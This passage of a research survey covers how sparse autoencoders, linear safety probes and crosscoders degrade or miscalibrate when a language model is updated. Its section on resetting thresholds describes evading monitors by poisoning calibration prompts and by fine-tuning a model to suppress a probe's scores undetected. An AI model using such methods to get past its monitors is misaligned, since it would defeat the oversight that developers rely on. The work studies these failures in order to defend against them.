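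Other researchers have used frozen SAEs in a similar way while teaching a language model one task after another. *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures changes to the model in the coordinates of a frozen SAE. *SAE-FD* (2026) penalises changes in the overall direction of the SAE's output and in the strength of individual features.

### Five generations of training on a model's own text

Most of these studies look at a single update. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same SAE across five successive updates. The researchers trained a model on about 5 million tokens of its own text, then had the updated model write the text for the next round. This is an exaggerated version of what may happen as language models write more of the web.

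Any further training would change a model somewhat, so they also trained a control. It started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps, but on fresh human text in each generation. They define damage as the difference between the two lines at the same generation, signed so that a positive number means the model trained on its own text did worse. They ran the experiment on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

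The models themselves were worse after five generations, with perplexity on human text 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

The frozen SAE also did worse in each successive generation of Pythia. Reconstruction error and the number of active features both grew relative to the control, for dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and for three SAE designs. The largest dictionary deteriorated most. In Gemma, the effect was greater in deeper layers. Performance hardly changed for the layer 5 SAE, got moderately worse for the layer 12 SAE, and got much worse for the layer 19 SAE, which kept deteriorating. Chopra also found the largest changes in the deepest layer he examined, although the two studies used different kinds of training.

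Gupte and colleagues then retuned the original SAE on each new model. This removed most of the reconstruction damage in Pythia and nearly all of it in Gemma, so a suitable dictionary could still easily describe the new activations with a few features.

The result was different for single features. Gupte and colleagues used 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text. In Pythia, probes that used only one, two or five SAE features became less accurate from generation to generation, and retuning did not restore their accuracy. Probes that used all the features stayed close to the control throughout, so the information was still there but spread across more features.

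A second test switches off the features most associated with an irrelevant property, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier of professions improves. This test also showed damage in Pythia, which retuning did not reliably remove. A third test checks whether switching off the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. It showed almost no damage.

The Gemma results for single features are mixed. Sparse probes lost accuracy most clearly at the middle layer, where retuning mostly restored it. The late layer had by far the worst reconstruction, but the accuracy of its sparse probes rose and fell without a trend. The finding that single features become less useful is therefore limited to one layer of one small twelve-layer model.

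The study also has only one training run for each line of models. Its error bars come from retuning the SAE with different seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the five generations were repeated. The reconstruction damage grows steadily, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller and less regular effects on single features could be partly noise. Comparing effect sizes between Pythia and Gemma would also be unwise, because Gemma's low-precision training may have rounded some small updates to zero.

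### Why an old dictionary goes stale

Gupte and colleagues explain why retuning helps with a simplified SAE that has no cutoff and no sparsity. It describes each activation $h$ using $k$ directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix $W$. Encoding and decoding together multiply $h$ by $P = WW^\top$, which keeps the part of $h$ that lies in those directions and drops the rest. If the activations average zero and have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected error is

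$$\mathcal{L}(P;\Sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Ph\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma)$$

This is the total variance minus the variance that $P$ keeps. The best $P$ therefore keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance, which are the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma$.

Now let training change the covariance from $\Sigma_0$ to $\Sigma_t$. The frozen dictionary still uses $P_0$, the best choice for the old model, while a fully retuned one would use $P_t$. The staleness penalty is the difference in error:

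$$S_t = \mathcal{L}(P_0;\Sigma_t) - \mathcal{L}(P_t;\Sigma_t) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0$$

To see what determines its size, call the new eigenvectors $u_i$ and their variances $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, and let $a_i = u_i^\top P_0 u_i$ be the share of direction $u_i$ that the old dictionary keeps. A perfect dictionary has $a_i = 1$ for the first $k$ directions and 0 for the others. The shares always add up to $k$, so whatever the old dictionary loses among the first $k$ directions, it spends on the others. Call that amount $m$. Then

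$$S_t = \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i(1-a_i) - \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i a_i, \qquad (\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,m \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,m$$

The amount $m$ equals the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new subspaces. With two dimensions and one feature, the two limits are equal, and the penalty is $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\sin^2\theta$. If the variances are 9 and 1 and training has turned the main direction by 30 degrees, the penalty is 8 × 0.25 = 2. The error then rises from 1 to 3, and the FVU from 0.1 to 0.3. Retuning the dictionary brings the FVU back to 0.1.

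Training on human text also makes the dictionary fit the model less well. Retuning the dictionary removes this penalty for both lines of models, so the gap between them shrinks by the difference between their penalties. Gupte and colleagues saw the reconstruction gap shrink this way.

Training can also make activations larger without changing the eigenvectors, by adding the same amount of variance in every direction. $S_t$ is then zero, but larger activations cross a fixed threshold more often, so an SAE with such a threshold would have more active features. A rise in $L_0$ is therefore weaker evidence that the dictionary is out of date than a rise in reconstruction error.

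The simplified SAE can't account for the FVU of 1.28 in CLIP. It only drops part of an activation, so its error can't exceed the total variance and its FVU can't exceed 1. A real SAE adds up the directions of whichever features are active. If the wrong features are active, the sum can be further from the activation than the average activation is, so the FVU can exceed 1. A shift in the average activation, which the derivation leaves out, could have the same effect.

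### Perfect reconstruction with less useful features

The same simplified SAE shows how reconstruction can recover while single features do not. Take two features along the horizontal and vertical axes, and a concept that the first one holds alone, so that an activation containing the concept has features $z = (1, 0)$. Now rotate both features by 45 degrees:

$$W' = WQ, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z' = Q^\top z = (0.71,\; -0.71)$$

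The concept now activates both features, each with magnitude 0.71. Reconstruction is still perfect, because $W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. A probe on both features can still recover the concept exactly by computing $0.71z'_1 - 0.71z'_2 = 1$.

A probe given only the first feature receives $0.71(z_1 + z_2)$, which mixes the concept with whatever the second feature used to represent. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this value explains only half of the variance in the concept. Gupte and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia, where probes using all the features did well and probes using one feature did badly.

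The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happened in Pythia. A real SAE can't rotate as freely as the one in the example, because its features can't be negative and sparsity makes some sets of directions better than others. The model itself may also have spread the information out. Training a new SAE from scratch on the last generation would help distinguish these explanations. If its single features were as informative as the original ones, the retuned dictionary would have caused the spread, not the model.

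### Whether a changed reading means changed concepts

Chopra argues that any change in a frozen SAE's output reflects a genuine shift in the model's representation, since the SAE itself stays the same. The output for the same text can indeed change only if the model's activations have changed, but the model may still use the same concepts. In the rotation example, suppose the model's activations rotate by 45 degrees and the later layers adjust to match. The model computes exactly what it did before, but a frozen SAE would now show two partly active features where it used to show one. With two features in two dimensions, its reconstruction would still be perfect.

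Morelli and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning "erases ~80% of semantic concepts" in CLIP, but their SAE can't support that claim. With an FVU of 1.28, the SAE's list of active features hardly describes the fine-tuned model, so a concept may remain in the model even if its feature is missing from the list. The model did change a great deal, as shown by the CKA of 0.40, which doesn't depend on the SAE.

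When the dictionary still fits the changed model, some changes in its feature readings reflect real changes in what the model does. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, making one list for the base version of Gemma-2-2B and one for the chat version. Only 5 features were on both lists. They combined each list into an approximation of the direction that controls refusal. Removing the chat model's version cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base model's version left it at about 70%. The chat model therefore uses features found with the frozen SAE to refuse. However, the base model's prompts had a different format, which may account for some of the difference between the lists.

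In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and read its activations through the same SAE before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random features did not. This control is weak because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text, so zeroing them does nothing. Random features that were equally active would have made a fairer comparison.

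Their next experiment is more convincing. They left the model unchanged and put worked solutions into the prompt. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were the same as after fine-tuning. These changes occurred in the model the SAE was trained on, so a poor fit between the dictionary and an altered model can't explain them. Fine-tuning probably made the model rely more on features connected with mathematics, though Zhang and colleagues assume that each feature still means the same thing afterwards.

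A changed reading is good evidence of changed concepts if the old SAE reconstructs the new model's activations almost as well as the old model's, and switching the feature on or off in the new model has the effect expected from its label. The base-to-chat results on refusal come close to meeting both conditions. Chopra's feature similarities don't show whether the concepts changed without a noise floor and a test of what the changed features do.

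When reconstruction has clearly worsened, the next step is to test whether a change of coordinates would repair it. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAE weights between models of different sizes with an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds an offset. The same method could connect two versions of one model. If the old features were again active on the same texts after mapping, the update would have moved the information without removing it. If they were not, even though the map fitted new text well, a real change in the model would be the more likely explanation.

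## Probes reused on a changed model

A probe is much smaller than an SAE, and a team that has kept its labelled training prompts can quickly refit the probe to a new model. But the team first has to notice that the old probe no longer works. After an update, the old probe may no longer score harmful requests higher than harmless ones. It may also still rank them correctly, but with an alarm threshold that no longer separates them.

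### Twelve updates and four targets

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen linear probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe targeted harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, or prompts that are actually unsafe rather than just unsafe-sounding. Duan calls the last target refusal-compliance, although its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refused them. The high-stakes prompts came from templates, so results on them are weak evidence about real conversations.

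Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, whose correction to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction like Duan's contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Duan trained one correction on general instructions, one on refusing harmful requests and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Duan tested each one twice, once as a separate add-on and once merged into $W$. The last update was QLoRA, which quantizes the model to four bits and trains a LoRA correction on top of it. This correction was trained on safety data.

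The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in six layers, with five probes per layer trained on different subsamples. Each cell is one combination of model, target, update, layer and probe. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
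|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and Duan suggests that this usually preserves the activations that probes use as well.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four fine-tunes of each model, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. Merged and separate versions of a correction don't count as different fine-tunes, because merging it into the weights hardly changes the model and the two versions failed in almost exactly the same cells. Duan's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent and are therefore too narrow. Retraining the safety correction with other seeds moved the median change in AUC by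 up to 0.024, which is large compared with a median of −0.037.

Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging, but the training data may explain the difference, because the QLoRA row covers one correction trained on safety data while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* compares the two methods on the same refusal examples, and adding quantization to fine-tuning made little difference there. In Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 0.093 to 0.098 of AUC after QLoRA and 0.080 to 0.097 after LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, they lost 0.048 to 0.058 after QLoRA and 0.051 to 0.081 after LoRA.

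### Which probes fail most often

Duan's failure rates for each target include the quantization cells, where failures were rare. Only 16 of the 768 large drops occurred there, so we can estimate the rates for fine-tuning alone. The table gives ranges because we don't know which targets those 16 drops belonged to.

| Target | Median AUC before update | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
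|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |

The personal-data probes almost always got worse. One of the three LoRA corrections directly changed how the model handles personal data, which probably contributed. These probes were also the weakest to begin with, so a smaller drop was enough to take them below 0.70, and 28% of them ended below it. Duan adds that personal data is a narrow property of the text, which a model may represent in directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs.

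Refusal-compliance probes may not always be this stable. *Relative Representations* used the same collection of prompts and one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B, and its ordinary probes lost 0.05 or more in three of four refusal fine-tunes. The fine-tuning data differed, and the strength of the training may have differed too. Developers should therefore test a probe even if its target did well in Duan's ranking.

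AUC also understates some of the losses. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUC was only 0.014, but the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. A monitor that raises few alarms depends on the highest-scoring examples, which have little weight in the AUC.

### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe fails if the updated model has discarded the information or now encodes it in a different direction. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. The information in those cells had mostly survived, but the old probes were using the wrong direction, which is called drift.

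If drift is the problem, it should be possible to repair the probe without labels. Take a set of ordinary prompts that are not part of the test. Run each of them through the old model and the updated one, and record the activations $h_i$ and $h'_i$ at the probe's layer. Then look for a matrix $R$ that turns the new activations back into the old ones:

$$\min_R\; \sum_i \lVert R\,h'_i - h_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert R\rVert^2$$

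The second term keeps the entries of $R$ small so that $R$ does not fit noise. This method is called ridge regression. The Procrustes method instead allows only rotations and reflections. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim (2026) tried both methods in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

When a new request arrives, the monitor takes the updated model's activation $h'$, multiplies it by $R$ and applies the old probe. The result is

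$$w\cdot(R\,h') + b = (R^\top w)\cdot h' + b$$

so the repair amounts to a new linear probe with the direction $R^\top w$. Suppose harmful prompts used to lie at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), and an update turned everything by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe reads the first coordinate and now gets 0 for both. After realignment it reads the second coordinate, which separates them perfectly. If the update had put both kinds of prompt at the same point, no matrix could have separated them again.

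Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, because a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, and most stale probes had never fallen below 0.70. The averages are more convincing. The personal-data probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the probes for harmful requests returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Using a random rotation, or pairing each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt, made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models correctly.

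Some updates degrade the information itself. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of names with a task for each, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one name. They trained a probe to read the answer from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, then tracked the probe's accuracy as the model went through reinforcement learning on coding problems. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe, and to 0.792 with a probe refitted at every checkpoint.

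Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's experiments. The other half may reflect a real change in the model, whose own accuracy on lists of ten names fell from 59% to 51% over the same training. But Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison does not distinguish a rotation from a loss of information. In another measurement they report from the same training run, refitted probes showed no detectable trend. The raw data behind these results are not yet public.

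### Predicting which probes to check

Duan also tried to predict the fall in AUC before testing the updated model, using information such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the average activations of the two classes. When Duan left out one update at a time, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best baseline, a simple table of past averages.

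Some of this advantage may come from the duplicated updates. When Duan left out a LoRA correction, its merged version stayed in the training data with nearly identical results. A predictor given the correction's purpose can use that version, but a table that looks up updates by name can't. Leaving out a whole model is a harder test and closer to what a developer faces. In that test, the predictor's correlation was 0.67 and the table's was 0.64, a difference smaller than the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance.

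Such a ranking could help decide which probes to test first when there are dozens across many layers. It has little use for a single monitor, because testing it takes only one pass of stored prompts through the new model.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The AUC is then 0.983. If the developer accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 and the monitor catches 75% of harmful requests.

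Now an update raises every score by 0.5. The AUC stays the same, but the false-positive rate becomes

$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - 0.5) = 1 - \Phi(1.83) = 3.4\%$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The monitor now catches 88% of harmful requests, but it also raises more than three times as many false alarms. If the update had lowered every score by 0.5 instead, the false-positive rate would have fallen to 0.2% and the share of harmful requests caught to 57%.

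Shire and Kim found that this happens with real releases. They trained probes to detect harmful requests on one public model, set the threshold at 1% false positives, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to a later version. Their main results cover 16 pairs of models, two of which they tested on two datasets. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of these 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. Yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. The table gives some of the cases.

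| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
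| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures because it is an average over many random splits of the data. The last row is the most worrying for safety, because the monitor lost half of its detections and a developer who checked only the AUC would have seen a change of 0.004.

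Real updates also change the spread of the scores. When Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90% of 63 cases. Among the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, it was that close in 77%, compared with 41% when they adjusted only the mean. So most of the failure is a shift and stretch of the scores, which changes the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold but not the ranking of requests. The probe's direction still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

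The study is less clear about which releases are risky. The rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases in the first group, mostly updates from base to chat models, and in 2 of 9 in the second, mostly updates between chat models. The kind of update may not explain this difference, because Shire and Kim gave the models in the first group plain text without the chat format and chose those pairs without a written rule.

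The choice of tokens matters too. The main probes averaged activations over many tokens. When Shire and Kim used only the last token in the second group and chose the layer again, the probes reused after the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat raised too few alarms instead of too many.

### Resetting the threshold

A developer can detect this failure without labelling new prompts by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many exceed the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of release and layer, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on Duan's AUC criteria. The count also cleared 89% of the remaining cases. It makes some mistakes because only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts exceed the threshold before the update, and a number that small varies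 a lot by chance.

The same prompts can then be used to set a new threshold. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A new threshold does not necessarily restore detection, however. After the update to Mistral's chat model, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40% before the update.

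Realigning a probe does not ensure that its old threshold still works. The AUC was fine both before and after realignment, but ridge regression left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. The Procrustes method missed by that much in 6 of 9 cases in the first group and 4 of 9 in the second. A realignment matrix can be accurate enough to preserve the ranking of prompts but still move scores across the threshold. Duan's 111 successful repairs therefore show that the probes could rank prompts again, but not that their old thresholds were usable.

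The stored prompts also give an attacker a new target. With 1,000 prompts and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold is set so that ten of them score above it. If someone replaces ten harmless prompts with harmful ones that score higher than all the others, those ten account for every allowed false alarm, and the threshold ends up above the scores of all the remaining harmless prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught only 0.6–1.7% of harmful requests.

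Someone who controls the update can hide a probe's failure from careful checks. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 to lower the probe's score for one category of harmful prompt without changing its other scores. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUC check or a label-free check based on harmless prompts. Both checks missed the drop because the fine-tuning hardly affected the harmless prompts and a single category has little effect on the overall AUC.

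A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three successful attempts. But Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack, and the attacker did not try to evade it. A set like this also protects only the categories it contains.

### Probes that read angles to fixed examples

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, a developer could train one that depends less on a particular model's coordinates. *Relative Representations* does this with anchors, a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts. For a text $x$, let $g(x)$ be the activations from all the model's layers joined into one long vector. The method replaces this vector with its angles to the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

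$$r_j(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}\right)$$

The probe takes only these $k$ angles as input. Two models of different sizes both produce $k$ angles, so the same probe can be applied to both. If one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, the angles are identical.

Anchor probes lost less AUC than ordinary probes after refusal fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchor probes lost at most 0.012, while ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081. On Qwen2.5-3B, anchor probes lost 0.033 to 0.042, and ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098.

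However, resistance to rotation can't be the main reason, because these tests compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations from the old model, and rotating only one side changes the angles between them. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model would have cancelled a rotation, but it gave mixed results and was worse in several cases. Using several layers together seems to matter more, since anchor probes that read a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 0.130, more than the ordinary probes. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers joined together would show how much the anchors contribute.

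Anchors are more clearly useful when the new model is unrelated to the old one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and coordinates, so an ordinary probe for one will run on the other, but it did no better than chance in the paper's main tests. Across six models from three families, transferred anchor probes detected unsafe answers with an AUC of 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchor probes trained and tested on the same model.

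The transferred probes did much worse on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI outside this group, scoring 0.575 and 0.669. The first figure is unreliable because very few of the newer models' answers in that dataset were unsafe. A clearer test used probes trained to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct. Those trained on other models scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.79, so the information was present in its activations but the transferred probes could not detect it.

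Thresholds are also a problem here. In one test of transfer between models, AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while the share of positive examples caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. Even a probe that transfers well by AUC needs to be checked at the false-positive rate the developer intends to use.

### From small adapters to a new release

A full release can damage a probe less than a small LoRA update does, even though it usually changes many more weights, so Duan's LoRA results don't set a lower limit on the damage. Shire and Kim's public releases included complete base-to-chat training, yet the AUC barely moved, while Duan's small corrections lowered it by 0.05 or more in over 40% of cells.

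Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference, but it probably comes partly from the probes. Shire and Kim chose the best layer and averaged over many tokens, while Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token. Earlier work found that models represent refusal at that token, which comes right before the answer, so fine-tuning on refusals may disturb it more. When Shire and Kim read the last token in their second group, the largest fall in AUC was 0.048.

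The amount of training is also a poor guide to how far off a probe's thresholds will be. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the thresholds were furthest off after only 25. The training data mattered much more. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 10 across the layers, compared with 1.6 for general instructions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but they have not shown that this causes the error.

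The exact failure rates in these studies are not a reliable guide to what will happen to a commercial model, because the updates to existing weights covered models of at most 9 billion parameters, and only one training run used reinforcement learning on coding, which is now a large part of how developers train their strongest models. Whatever the exact rates, even an update that looks minor can change a probe's behaviour, and re-measuring takes little effort. If a developer pretrains the next model from scratch, the old probe may not run at all. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the activations have different sizes.

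It is also uncertain how often anyone leaves a probe and its threshold unchanged in a real product. Shire and Kim say their study assumes this and makes no claim about any deployed system. They cite work by Kramár and colleagues, which informed the probes Google uses against misuse of Gemini and evaluates probes at a threshold chosen on validation data. None of the four studies discussed here documents how an AI developer rechecks its probes between releases. Shire and Kim do cite a computer security example in which Berlin recalibrates a detector on harmless examples at every model release so that a given threshold keeps the same false-positive rate.

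## Dictionaries trained on two models at once

When a frozen SAE fits an updated model badly, researchers can't tell from the score whether the model's concepts changed or the model just represents the same concepts in different directions. A crosscoder avoids part of this problem because its dictionary is trained on both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed crosscoders in 2024, and researchers have used them mainly to list what fine-tuning adds to a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that many entries on such a list can be artifacts of the way the crosscoder was trained.

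### One feature with two directions

Suppose the two models are a base model and the chat model made from it. Both read the same text $x$, which gives two activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder combines them into a single score for each feature $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

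ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then has two directions for each feature, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and uses them to build a separate reconstruction for each model (plus a fixed offset, left out here):

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The original design minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty with weight $\mu$:

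$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert + \mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

If only the chat model has a concept, a base direction for it would raise the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths (norms) of the two directions:

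$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

If a feature's base direction has length 1.8 and its chat direction has length 2.0, $\Delta_j$ is 0.55. Minder and colleagues count a feature as shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as "chat-only" if it is at least 0.9. If the lengths are 0.2 and 2.0, $\Delta_j$ is 0.95, so the feature is chat-only. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

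The two directions can also point different ways, which helps with drift. If an update has only rotated a concept, a crosscoder can represent it as one feature with two directions of equal length.

### Features that only look new

The sparsity penalty can make a concept look new even when both models have it. This can happen in two ways, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

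Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the chat activation along its own direction, but only 0.5 to the base activation. Let the feature's score be 1, and let everything else that the crosscoder gets wrong amount to an error of 10 in each model, at right angles to the concept. With $\mu = 0.04$, close to the value used for Gemma, leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction raises the loss by

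$$\tfrac12\sqrt{10^2 + 0.5^2} - \tfrac12\cdot 10 = 0.006$$

For the base model, including the concept would add 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the penalty, so the loss is lower when the base direction has length zero. For the chat model, leaving the concept out would raise the loss by 0.22, so the chat direction keeps a length of about 2.2. This gives $\Delta_j = 1$ even though both models have the concept.

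Latent decoupling happens because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If the shared feature has score $\alpha$, splitting it into a base-only and a chat-only copy gives

$$\alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) = \alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + 0\big) + \alpha\big(0 + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss doesn't penalize the split. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, though, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so some pairs may reflect a real change, in which both models represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

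### A test for new features

To check a supposedly new feature, Minder and colleagues measure how much of it they can find in the base model's activations. Their test, latent scaling, looks for the multiple of the feature's chat direction that fits the base activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

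They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat activations. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The ratio is 0.5 if the concept appears in the base model at full strength on only half of the texts where the feature is active, or at half strength on all of them. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a change in how often the concept appears from a change in its strength.

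The same calculation can show which artefact occurred. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the crosscoder's error on the base model, while under latent decoupling other features supply the concept in the base model's reconstruction.

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ texts, it keeps the $nk$ highest scores (each multiplied by the summed lengths of the feature's directions) and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a shared feature into a pair uses two of these limited places instead of one, so training discourages it. The table counts a feature as falsely labelled new if its ratio was above 0.6.

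| Models compared | Labelled new, original loss | False | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

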